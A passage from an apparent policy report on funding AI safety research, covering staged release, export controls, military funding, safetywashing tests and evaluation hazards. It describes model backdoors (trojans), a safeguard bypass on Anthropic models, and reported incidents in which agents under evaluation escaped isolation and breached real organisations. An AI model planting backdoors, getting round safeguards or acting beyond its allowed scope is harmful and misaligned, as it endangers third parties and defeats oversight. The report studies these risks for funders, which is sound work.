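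Staged release means giving a result to a small, vetted group first and possibly widening access later. The flaw-finding team could share its tasks only with laboratories it trusted. Unlike a licence, this can keep the tasks from criminals, as long as every laboratory stores them securely. But outsiders could not rerun the tests, and a little-known group with a good reason to ask might be refused. Somebody would also have to handle requests for years, but DSIT's money might run out after six months.

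British export rules may make staged release harder than full publication. According to Imperial College London, information is not in the public domain if people have to register for it or if access is restricted to certain people. So if the tasks counted as controlled technology, it seems the team would need a licence to share them with a trusted laboratory in Canada, but not once it had lawfully made them public.

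American rules on AI models have also exempted published work. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) describes a January 2025 rule that controlled the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced models. It applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, unless the developer had published the weights. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and later formally rescinded it, as Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports.

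A much larger restriction on access came in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). Public reports linked the order to a way of bypassing the models' safeguards and using their full ability to find unknown software flaws and write exploits. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

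Two weeks later the department exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos. Fable returned on 1 July with more safeguards, but Mythos was still limited to approved American institutions that month, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. The government did all this by unpublished letter. A British team with a grant to evaluate either model would presumably have lost access mid-project, whatever its intentions.

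Restricting a benchmark is a much smaller step than restricting a leading AI model, and a university can vet laboratories by their security and purpose instead of their nationality. Staged release seems worth its drawbacks for the flaw-finding team's exploits, which would save an attacker real work. It is harder to justify for the old flaws and their fixes, because the programs are open source and their developers have already published those fixes.

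## Military and intelligence funding of open AI safety research

US military and intelligence agencies fund a good deal of AI safety research at universities and usually let the researchers publish it. Horizon Europe funds only civil research, so it would exclude any of this work that has a stated military purpose, even if the results were published openly.

### Why most of this research stays open

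The basic rule is in a directive signed by President Reagan, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), usually known as NSDD-189. It says that the results of federally funded fundamental research at colleges, universities and laboratories should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the funding agency has to classify the research. The agency should decide whether to classify it before making the award, and should review its grants periodically afterwards.

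The government worried that the Soviet bloc was acquiring American technology for its armed forces. But a National Academy of Sciences study sponsored by the Pentagon and NSF found that universities and open publication had contributed little to this.

Unless a statute allows it, an agency under the directive can't restrict unclassified fundamental research case by case, the way the Alignment Project's funders can. The exception covers laws such as export controls. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, complained soon after the directive was issued that a careful reading of it and its cover memorandum revealed a loophole.

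Officials have not always followed the rule against security restrictions on unclassified fundamental research. *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), describes a 2008 Pentagon memo telling defence agencies to stop imposing them, after complaints that they had increased since the attacks of 11 September 2001. FAS (2010) reported a nearly identical memo two years later but could not tell what had prompted it.

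The US definition of "fundamental" research is broader than the one in the British export rules. It includes both basic and applied research, provided that researchers ordinarily publish the results. A university study of how to detect hidden faults in AI models could therefore be fundamental in the United States despite its practical aim, but the British guidance would probably not treat it as basic.

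The Pentagon's budget separates basic research (line 6.1) from applied research (line 6.2), which addresses a recognised need. The budget line shows how close the Pentagon thinks a project is to being useful, but it doesn't determine whether the results will be public.

The Department of War (DOW), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, funds basic research at universities through the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI). ExecutiveGov's *DOW Picks 20 University Teams for $150M MURI Awards* reports that MURI awarded $150 million for the 2026 fiscal year to 20 teams, chosen from 451 initial submissions. *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation* (Ventsias, 2026) describes a $7.5 million MURI project to make AI more dependable by combining machine learning with logical rules. The team will release open-source software and test it on problems such as autonomous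 systems and emergency response.

### DARPA's explainable AI programme

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, set out a four-year programme to develop AI systems that could explain their decisions to users. The programme was based on the observation that the most accurate methods, such as deep learning, tended to be the hardest to explain. Teams could change how a deep-learning model learns so that its internal features make more sense to people, use a simpler kind of model, or fit an easily understood approximation to a finished model's inputs and outputs.

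DARPA chose its two groups of test problems to match two military needs. Intelligence analysts have to decide which recommendations to pursue from software that raises many false alarms. People who test autonomous vehicles or aircraft need to know why a system acts as it does before deciding how to use it on missions.

DARPA did not require teams to use military data and suggested public data sets and simulators, including some from OpenAI. Teams worked on their own problems for 18 months and then on common problems for another 30, while an evaluator measured how accurate their models were and whether the explanations helped users.

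For its Explainable Artificial Intelligence programme, DARPA strongly encouraged open-source software and also wanted at least "Government Purpose Rights", which let the government and its contractors use the results for government purposes, including military ones. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha presented the work to other researchers as relevant to medicine, finance and transport as well as defence. Gunning managed the programme, so he had an interest in making it sound widely useful, but explanations of an AI system's decisions plainly could help a doctor as well as an intelligence analyst.

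### IARPA's search for hidden faults

IARPA, the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA, began its TrojAI programme in 2020. A trojan is a backdoor deliberately hidden in a model. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* describes a model that tells soldiers from civilians by their clothing. An attacker could make it classify anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, explains that IARPA concentrated on finished models because many organisations get models from outside suppliers and can't inspect the training data. University and company teams therefore wrote detectors, which evaluators ran on models the teams had not seen.

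Some trojan detectors looked for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model, which was quick but worked much less well on large models. Others worked backwards to find an input that would set off the trojan, which took far more computing but was arguably the most successful approach as models grew. Detectors that worked on image models often failed on language models, and nobody found a way to be sure that a trojan had been completely removed. Reese and colleagues consider the traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models.

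The teams also found "natural trojans", weaknesses that nobody planted. For instance, a model might learn to associate cows with grass, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut. Some of the detection methods can help find and fix such faults, so the research is useful even to a company with no reason to fear sabotage.

IARPA shared data sets with outside researchers, and NIST, the US standards institute, ran a public leaderboard. Reese and colleagues had hoped for more outside participation than they got, though researchers around the world did use the data. Their report explains how the evaluators inserted triggers into different kinds of models. This information has some potential for misuse, but academic researchers had already published many such attacks.

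### AI Forge

The main current example is AI Forge, which DARPA and NSF developed with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body at NIST. DARPA's *AI Forge* (June 2026) covers interpretability, robustness against deliberate attack, and AI control (making systems reliably do what people intend). The list of problems draws on a workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. According to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, on the programme's website, the second round adds AI assurance, which includes giving grounds to keep trusting a system as conditions change.

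DARPA justifies the whole programme on the grounds that the armed forces need AI that works in life-or-death situations and sometimes acts faster than people can supervise it. It argues that companies neglect these problems because solving them brings no immediate commercial return. Open Philanthropy made a similar argument in its technical safety call.

The programme is fairly small. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, a reprint of a government press release, puts it at $40 million. Projects last 12 months, with budgets capped at $1.5 million each in the first round. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* states that deliverables should use permissive open-source licences. In August 2026 the site listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results, so it is too early to say how open the programme will be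 in practice.

Participation will be more restricted than access to the results. Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead a project, and other foreign researchers need approval to take part in the pitch stage.

Much of the AI Forge list could have come from a civilian safety funder. DARPA wants secure test environments that contain an untrustworthy agent, and models that stop and ask for guidance when they are unsure. Both goals closely resemble the Alignment Project's two challenges.

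The military purpose shows more in how DARPA defines the problems. It wants containment "without degrading mission effectiveness". It also holds that the operational benefits of systems that keep learning while in use outweigh the risks, so researchers should make such learning secure. A civilian safety funder might have asked whether these systems should learn in the field at all.

One AI Forge challenge, listed under interpretability, is also meant to advance AI systems that plan and carry out scientific research on a computer. That part is capability research, although most of the challenge is about checking the results. In NSF's announcement, a senior official promised "advancements in AI capabilities" from the programme.

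### A critical study of defence funding calls

In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) argue that funding calls presented as basic research enlist academics in military aims. They started with 46,175 federal grant solicitations collected by Dan Bateyko, co-author of *One Bad NOFO?*, and narrowed them to 7,187 covering 16 years.

The study tracked three programmes labelled as basic research: MURI, the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship and Minerva, which funds social science. It also searched the corpus for DARPA documents that mention AI, found 101 results from 2010 to 2023, and closely read some of those with explicit battlefield uses.

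Widder and colleagues found a recurring pattern they call "one small problem". In a funding call, the funder praises an existing method, points out that it doesn't yet work in realistic conditions, and asks for research to fix that. Working on the fix directs the research towards military conditions. Funders also remind applicants that officials will rank proposals partly by their relevance to defence priorities.

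Such priorities can change, as they did in the fellowship's neuroscience topic. In 2016 the topic included brain-machine interfaces to help people recover from traumatic brain injury. In later years the interfaces were meant to connect soldiers with AI systems, and most of the topic concerned what brain research could contribute to AI.

Some of the DARPA calls cover work that a civilian funder would describe as safety research. In a 2022 call on assured learning and reasoning, DARPA sought better guarantees for autonomous systems because trust was "key to DoD's success in adoption of autonomy". The expected benefits included faster operations and letting soldiers act from further away.

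### What funding calls can and cannot show

A call for proposals is good evidence of what an agency told researchers it wanted. If officials say they will rank proposals by military relevance, applicants have a reason to choose militarily relevant problems, whatever they think of the military. The claim that calls steer research is therefore well supported, at least as a claim about incentives.

It is harder to tell how much these funders steer the research. The study did not examine which proposals won or what the winning teams did. A mathematician may add a paragraph about drones to a proposal and then do the work she had already planned. Measuring the effect would require comparing researchers' topics before and after their awards, preferably alongside those of similar rejected applicants.

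Academic research also influences military funders. Funding calls mention techniques such as generative adversarial networks shortly after they become prominent among academics, so officials seem partly to be following the field. Widder and colleagues recognise this and call the relationship "mutual enlistment". They say their aim is "less to attribute intent" to individual officials or academics than to trace how military problems become research problems.

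The battlefield examples come from DARPA calls that contain explicit military uses, so they show what some calls look like but not how common such calls are. The text of a call also doesn't show what happened later, and a call that never mentions weapons could still lead to one. One DARPA document from 2010 describes a hypothetical camera that predicts that a boy approaching a soldier will hand him a box. This shows what DARPA hoped for, but we would need contracts, test reports or procurement records to know whether any army used the result.

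I would therefore accept the narrower version of the claim.

Academics can infer little from the "basic research" label about whether a funder has a military use in mind, but funders often state that use openly in their calls for proposals.

### Arguments for and against the funding

The simplest argument for this funding is that unreliable military systems kill people by accident. If an army uses a model to distinguish soldiers from civilians, it is better for someone to check the model for hidden faults. Because the results are public, hospitals and banks can use the same methods. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, posted on LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers, supports the programme as a crucial step in getting alignment research into government and military use.

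The main objection is that reliability also makes armed forces more willing to use AI. According to DARPA's *AI Forge* web page, the programme's working hypothesis is that it will lead to faster adoption by industry and federal agencies. If better safety methods halved the accident rate per mission but led an army to fly three times as many missions, accidents would rise by half. Intended harm, which safety research does nothing to reduce, would probably rise too.

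The objection depends on unreliability actually holding the armed forces back. The solicitation study contains evidence on both sides. A 2018 call referred to deep learning's "crippling fragility", and several calls banned deep-learning proposals, which suggests that reliability did matter. But from about 2020 the calls became much more enthusiastic in tone, while still mentioning many of the same faults. If the Pentagon was willing to go ahead before researchers had solved the problem, withholding safety research might leave it with the same number of systems and more accidents.

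A rule that prevents military secrecy can also make misuse easier. If the flaw-finding team built its benchmark with AI Forge money, for example, it could hardly combine the permissive licence with a field-of-use limit or a staged release.

Military funding also affects universities. HBCU Gameday's *North Carolina A&T receives huge grant from Dept. of War* (2026) describes a five-year, $10 million award for trustworthy AI and cyber defence, AI-enabled autonomy, and quantum computing. The university also plans to increase its capacity for sensitive or classified research. Its work on trustworthy AI might be entirely public and still train people who later do secret work, though the same is true of work funded by a civilian grant.

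### Whether the funder's identity is a useful sign

The funder's identity is a poor guide to a project's technical content. IARPA funded methods for finding backdoors, while Open Philanthropy, a charity, asked for models that contain them. AI Forge has both a military and a civilian sponsor. The solicitation study also has a link to defence money, since Gururaja acknowledges that military funding partly supports his work, though not that project.

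Some programmes have several purposes. *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026) describes CLARA, which aims to build AI components with strong guarantees for defence and commercial use. *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* (Military & Aerospace Electronics) gives example applications ranging from planning courses of action to medical decisions.

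Knowing who funds a team helps predict which test problems it will choose, who may join it and who is likely to use the results first. A civilian funder considering a team with defence money should ask about these directly. If the team uses public data, accepts foreign colleagues and releases all its software, its earlier defence funding should count for little. A team that needs restricted data or expects a classified follow-on contract deserves a closer look, even if its proposal is only about making AI safer.

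## Tests for telling safety research from capability research

A funder can't tell from a project's sponsor or stated aim whether the work will mainly make AI systems safer or more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses its title term to mean passing off capability gains as safety progress, and lists grant applications among the causes. Funders could check for this with a questionnaire about side effects, or by measuring how closely safety scores follow general ability. To assess misuse, they need a separate analysis of what attackers and defenders would gain from publication.

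### Measuring side effects on capabilities

Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety researchers to show that their work improves the balance between safety and general capabilities, such as accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning and planning. A team would first measure how much its method advances a safety goal, such as spotting unfamiliar inputs. It would then measure any change in ordinary performance, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test.

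A project passes this test easily if its safety score rises and its capability score does not. If both scores rise, the team has to show that safety improved by more than the capability gain alone would have produced. For example, more accurate image models tend to be better at spotting unfamiliar inputs, so a model with a new detection method should spot them better than other models of the same accuracy. A funder could not use this test to rank projects, because a gain in detection and a gain in resisting attacks have no common unit.

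As a precaution, Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest avoiding general capability gains altogether. This is stricter than the Cooperative AI Foundation's primary-contribution test, which would allow such a gain as a by-product. Some researchers object that they need more capable systems to study certain long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that plenty of other safety problems are neglected, and that the rest of the field will improve capabilities anyway. The second point has held up well, because AI companies have released far more capable models since 2022 without needing money from safety funders.

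### The self-assessment sheet

Hendrycks and Mazeika also wrote a sheet of 15 questions that researchers can answer about their own papers. The first eight cover how the work would reduce existential risk (the risk of permanently destroying humanity's potential), how fragile the results are, and whether competition would push companies to drop the method. The next six cover capabilities. Researchers explain why the work helps safety more than capabilities, and then argue against themselves by naming a way it could speed up capabilities or bring on a catastrophe. They also tick a box if the work:

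- advances tasks that capability researchers usually study
- helps with general goals such as reasoning, planning or efficiency
- concerns a skill that goes with general intelligence in people
- improves safety along with, or because of, other capabilities.

The last question leaves room for doubts. A tick is evidence against a project but does not settle the matter.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) filled in the sheet for the interpretability methods in *Representation Engineering*. They give a language model texts that differ in some respect, such as honesty, and look for a pattern in its internal activity that varies with the difference. They can then monitor the pattern, or strengthen it to make the model's answers more honest.

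The researchers answer on the sheet that their methods make it less likely that an AI system could pretend to share people's goals and later act against them. They argue that the methods do not improve general capabilities "in any broad way" because the model itself stays fixed and only its behaviour is nudged. The possible harm they list is that people might worry less about deceptive AI and race harder to build AI. They left the last two boxes on the list empty.

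The possible harm that Zou and colleagues name is social, though a reviewer might have expected a technical one too. In the same paper, they report raising a model's accuracy by 18.1 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. A year later, Ren and colleagues found that TruthfulQA scores were closely correlated with models' general capabilities. Seven people worked on both papers, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, who devised the sheet.

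The later finding does not prove the sheet wrong. Ren and colleagues compared different models, whereas Zou and colleagues improved the answers of a fixed model, perhaps by bringing out information it already contained. Still, customers would probably see a model that gets more answers right as a better product. If this sheet can leave out that commercial benefit, a sheet from a team that needs the money probably will too.

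Hendrycks and Mazeika are more candid about their own example, adversarial training (training a model on inputs designed to fool it). They write that it lowers ordinary accuracy and costs more, which helps it pass the capability questions. They also tick the box for competitive pressure, because those drawbacks keep most companies that classify images from using it. A funder that applied the strict rule without the first eight questions could end up funding very safe methods that nobody adopts.

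The sheet takes little time and can be used before an award, but at that stage the answers are forecasts. Applicants can game it by choosing a capability measure that their method is unlikely to affect. For example, a team whose method makes training cheaper could truthfully report that image accuracy had not changed. Reviewers can prevent some of this by choosing the measures themselves and asking for results halfway through the project.

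### How to compute a capabilities correlation

Ren and colleagues used a calculation instead of judgement. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. They rescaled the scores on each benchmark to have an average of 0 and the same spread. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmark scores that varies most across the models.

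If B is the table of rescaled scores, with one row per model and one column per benchmark, and w is the list of weights, then:

Capabilities score of model i = Bᵢ₁w₁ + Bᵢ₂w₂ + … + Bᵢ₁₂w₁₂

This single score captured about 71% of the variation among the chat models. Llama-3 70B Instruct scored 4.58, for example, and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat scored −7.56.

The researchers tested a safety benchmark by running it on the same models and arranging the scores so that higher meant safer. They then calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the models on the two scores. A correlation of 100% means the same order, −100% the reverse order, and near zero no consistent relation.

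Suppose five invented models have these scores:

| Model | Capabilities score | Misconceptions avoided | Jailbreaks resisted | Hazardous questions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 71% | 60% | 20% |
| B | 2.5 | 74% | 35% | 30% |
| C | 0.5 | 60% | 85% | 45% |
| D | −2.0 | 52% | 75% | 70% |
| E | −5.0 | 40% | 50% | 65% |

If no models tie, Spearman's rank correlation is ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's capability and safety ranks and n is the number of models. On misconceptions, only models A and B swap places, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. On jailbreaks, the models ranked 1 to 5 on capability rank 3, 5, 1, 2 and 4 on safety, so Σd² is 22 and the correlation is −10%. On hazardous questions, where a wrong answer counts as safer, Σd² is 38 and the correlation is −90%.

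A developer could raise the misconceptions score just by building a bigger model, so a funder should hesitate to accept that score as a measure of safety progress. The jailbreak score seems to measure something else, but its correlation would have been 40% without Model B, which shows how misleading a small set of models can be.

### What Ren and colleagues found

Around half of the safety benchmarks they tested correlated strongly with capabilities. They treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. These are some of the results for chat models:

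| Safety benchmark | What counts as safer | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Correct answers about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Better conversation | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Less discrimination in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreaks that people wrote | −31.4% |
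| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, chemical | Less hazardous knowledge | −81.1% |
| WMDP, cyber | Less hazardous knowledge | −86.0% |
| WMDP, biological | Less hazardous knowledge | −87.5% |

The name of a research area did not reliably predict how closely its measures correlated with general capability. For calibration (whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy), one common measure had a correlation of 20.1%, while another, the Brier score, had 95.5%. If a model gives answers with confidence c and a share p of them are correct, the Brier score is the average of (p − c)² plus the average of p(1 − p). The first part measures calibration, but the second shrinks as a model gets nearly everything right. An applicant who knows this can get a low or high correlation from the same data by choosing which measure to report.

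WMDP, the benchmark for weaponisation risk, tests knowledge that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Ren and colleagues inverted its scores, so the large negative numbers mean that more capable models had more hazardous knowledge and therefore worse safety scores. They conclude that this makes WMDP hard to use for safetywashing. The result is a good reason to fund work on removing such knowledge, since general progress won't remove it. It doesn't show that a new set of hazardous questions would be safe to publish.

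The inversion would be a problem for the flaw-finding team because the benchmark's result would depend on whether finding a flaw counts as defence or offence. If it counts as defence, as it might at OpenAI, the benchmark would probably have a strong positive correlation and look like capability research. If it counts as offence, as at Open Philanthropy, the same scores would give a strong negative correlation and the benchmark would pass.

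In a forum post about the paper *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, its authors explain that they meant the test for benchmarks whose scores researchers try to raise. They were not mainly concerned with "diagnostic" benchmarks, which show whether a model has reached some threshold of ability. This limit is sensible, but it leaves out much of the dangerous-capability evaluation that safety funders pay for. A developer may also try to raise the score on a test designed only for diagnosis.

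### Why a high or low correlation can mislead

A project can be useful even if its safety scores correlate highly with capabilities. Ren and colleagues would leave such problems to general progress, which is reasonable if that progress comes before the harm. The correlation may also result from earlier safety work. A commenter on the forum post noted that newer models tend to be both more capable and better protected, so the two scores can rise together without one causing the other. The post also expresses hope for training methods that make more safety properties improve automatically with capabilities. If a funder paid for such a method and it worked, the correlation would rise.

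A low correlation doesn't make a project good or harmless either. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which models judge whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" would score 0.690 on the benchmark's main measure, ahead of five of the 21 real models. A method for breaking through safeguards could also have a low correlation, because the correlation doesn't measure what an attacker could do with the results.

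Developers can also make a model look safer by making it less capable. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports that 24 of 40 agent benchmarks report only safety and don't measure whether the agent is still useful. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of 18 models, the small Llama-3.1-8B had the best score on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, but the second-lowest score on a hard science test. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt as safe, so the model's limited ability may explain part of its good score.

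The correlations change with the models tested. TruthfulQA seemed less tied to scale in weaker models, according to the forum post. Wang and colleagues found that one R-Judge measure had a correlation of 85% with general knowledge in their first nine models, but only 16% in 20 models. A different measure from the same benchmark had a correlation of 71% in those 20 models. Wang and colleagues ran each model only once and used a narrower measure of capability than Ren and colleagues, so their figures don't overturn the earlier ones, but they do suggest that a funder shouldn't reject a project over a correlation from a handful of models.

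Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) came closest to a recent replication in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, running 56 benchmarks on 53 models. Their results support the general suspicion of labels. Model rankings on BBQ-accuracy, a well-known bias test, followed rankings on reasoning tests more closely than they followed rankings on other bias tests. Ren and colleagues had reported a correlation of 76.8% between capabilities and a version of the same test.

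Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks with a similar format sometimes agreed more than benchmarks on the same subject. Many of the tests behind Ren and colleagues' capabilities score are multiple-choice, so a multiple-choice safety test might correlate with that score partly because they share a format.

Applicants can game the correlation by choosing which models to include. A forum commenter suggested adding models with strong safeguards to lower it artificially. A funder can make this harder by fixing the list of models and the scoring rule in advance, and by asking applicants to recalculate the correlation when new models come out.

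### Whether publication helps attackers more than defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, propose a way to judge whether publishing research would increase or reduce deliberate harm. They start with what attackers would have without the publication. Attackers gain little if they could easily make the discovery themselves or if they lack the skill or money to use it. Those who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", able to apply the knowledge but not to discover it.

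Who falls in that zone depends on what is released. A new insight mostly helps skilled groups that could not have come up with the idea themselves. Working code helps people with less skill, and a trained model helps those who can't afford the computing power to train one. AI agents that can turn a paper into a program have probably brought more unskilled attackers into the zone since 2020.

A publication helps defenders if it tells them something new that they can act on. Whether they can act depends on whether a good fix exists, how many people will work on it, and how easily it can reach everyone at risk. Software flaws often meet these conditions. A company can write a patch in weeks and send it out automatically, so publishing a flaw after warning the company usually helps defenders more than attackers.

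Many misuses of AI are harder to fix because they exploit ordinary social habits. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. People recognise one another by voice, and no update can quickly change that habit. Software that detects fake speech might help, but using it could mean monitoring calls and wrongly flagging real ones. Attackers can also train their systems to evade a detector once it is public.

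Disclosure therefore tends to help attackers more than defenders when many attackers are in the Goldilocks zone and defenders either already know about the problem or have no practical fix. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that this is true of a significant fraction of AI research with misuse risks, and more often than in computer security. They leave out the wider benefits of open science, so finding that disclosure favors attackers is a reason for caution but not a complete case against publishing.

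They also reject the excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing. Every team could use that excuse, and then all of them would publish, so researchers should consider what they would want the whole field to do.

The flaws and fixes in the flaw-finding benchmark are already public, so the analysis matters mostly for anything new the team releases, such as an agent trained to write exploits. That agent could help criminals who can't build one, while large software companies could probably build their own. Among defenders, small companies might gain the most, but they may be slow to install patches.

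A funder that asks for a list of planned releases during screening can do a rough version of this analysis before the award, but the answer will be better once the team has results. By then the funder needs a contractual right to delay publication, which DSIT's standard terms don't provide. Applicants can game the analysis by claiming that attackers already know what the work would reveal and that defenders want to learn it. Reviewers could ask them to name a defender who would use the work and say how long a fix would take.

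### Using the tests in a grant programme

No funder is publicly known to require the sheet, set a limit on capabilities correlation or score proposals with the offence–defence analysis. The Center for AI Safety came fairly close with a $250,000 prize competition, run with money from Schmidt Sciences, that required entrants' benchmarks to separate safety clearly from capabilities. Finished benchmarks are easier to judge than proposals, because a team can't run a benchmark before writing it.

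The capabilities correlation is therefore most useful before an award when applicants plan to measure success on an existing benchmark. A team with a new benchmark could report a correlation from a pilot version or at the end of the project. Running dozens of models would burden a small team, but funders could share the work. Desai and colleagues have released all their models' outputs and scores. A funder could use these to check many existing benchmarks without asking applicants to run anything.

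## Whether evaluation research can be kept apart from capability work

Funders can only partly separate evaluation research from capability work, because a good test of a dangerous ability also helps people improve that ability. They have more success separating an evaluation's products. They can openly fund general methods and keep the most sensitive tasks and answers private, but then fewer outsiders can check whether the tests work.

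### What other people can reuse

AI companies pay for some dangerous-capability testing through the AI Safety Fund, which they and several philanthropies started in late 2023 with over $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founding members are Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, now manages the fund. According to its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, 11 projects chosen from over 100 proposals share more than $5 million. A team at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign is evaluating the cybersecurity risks of agents that can operate a computer. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, is testing agents on tasks that could enable large-scale harm, and Faculty AI is automating the search for biosecurity risks.

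A developer could use the tasks, test environment and scorer from a project like the one at Illinois to train a better hacking agent. The companies behind the AI Safety Fund train agents, so they could reuse a grantee's published tasks more easily than most criminals.

Better tests also tend to make better training material. Open Philanthropy invited harder versions of AgentHarm, the benchmark of harmful tasks for agents. It wanted more realistic tasks because it had heard that models are easier to jailbreak when tasks mention a "John Doe" or use implausible websites. It also wanted to know whether agents pursue a harmful goal competently rather than just make a mistake. Training an agent on such tasks would give it practice at carrying out realistic crimes.

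There is little public evidence that any developer has trained a model on dangerous-capability tasks to make it better at them. But ordinary benchmarks do end up in training data. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of software repair, and said that leading models had seen some of the problems in training (The Decoder, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*). This may well have been accidental, because the problems come from public code. A published hacking benchmark could get into training data the same way.

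Evaluators themselves also improve models, through elicitation. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, this work had given the British institute's agent the best known score at the time on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. The agent also ranked third among general-purpose agents on SWE-bench Verified, so the institute had built an agent that also had obvious commercial uses.

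The institute needs strong elicitation so that ministers don't underestimate what an attacker could get out of a model. But a grant project whose main product was an agent built for this purpose would probably fail the Cooperative AI Foundation's primary-contribution test, and OpenAI's exclusion of offensive security might also rule it out. The large AI companies would probably gain little from a small team's elicitation methods, because they devote far more people and computing power to the same problem. Criminals could gain more, particularly from methods for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The institute plans to do more work on those models because they generally have weaker safeguards.

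Expert answers are hazardous in a different way, since a person can use them without any AI. The answer key to the Virology Capabilities Test, which AI companies use to assess biological risk, contains knowledge that few individual experts have. Expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, according to *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* by the research organisation Epoch AI.

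Criminals can also use the scores to choose a model. The AI Security Institute sends requests for help with crimes to a range of models and grades how substantial the answers are. It shares the findings with developers so that they can train their models to refuse. A public ranking would put more pressure on the developer of the worst-performing model, but would also direct criminals to that model. How much this matters depends largely on how much work the test takes. Anyone can ask five chatbots about embezzlement in an afternoon, whereas a comparison of how well models guide beginners through weeks of laboratory work would save an attacker a lot of effort.

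### Harm from the test itself

Running an evaluation can cause harm before anyone publishes anything. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). Later in July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*).

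A scope clause would not have prevented these breaches, because the tests had a legitimate purpose. The breaches happened at companies with large security budgets, so a funder shouldn't assume that a university team can contain a strong agent. Before making an award, it should ask how the team will isolate the test, who will watch it and who can stop it. The AI Security Institute often builds simulated websites and networks to test autonomous systems. These environments are expensive, but cutting them from the budget may make the project more dangerous.

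### WMDP and its proxy questions

Evaluators can make published answers less dangerous by asking about less dangerous things. The best-known example is WMDP, the weaponisation benchmark with a strongly negative capabilities correlation. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that its 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security cost over $200,000, or at least $54 each.

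To build the benchmark, academics and consultants first worked out how an attacker might use a model to develop a weapon. They then wrote questions about an earlier step, a related topic or a single component. For instance, they tested knowledge of how to create a new virus indirectly, with questions about published research on enhancing pathogens. Experts removed every question that any of them flagged as sensitive. Two further specialists checked each biology and chemistry question, and outside lawyers helped the team check the benchmark against US export-control rules.

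The researchers removed 122 sensitive biology questions but kept them as a private set to check whether the public questions were a good proxy for the real hazard. If the public questions were unrelated to that hazard, models might do well on one set and badly on the other. The two models they tested, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, had similar accuracy on both.

Li and colleagues then tried unlearning, which means training a model to lose particular knowledge. Their method minimises this quantity:

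L = L_forget + α × L_retain

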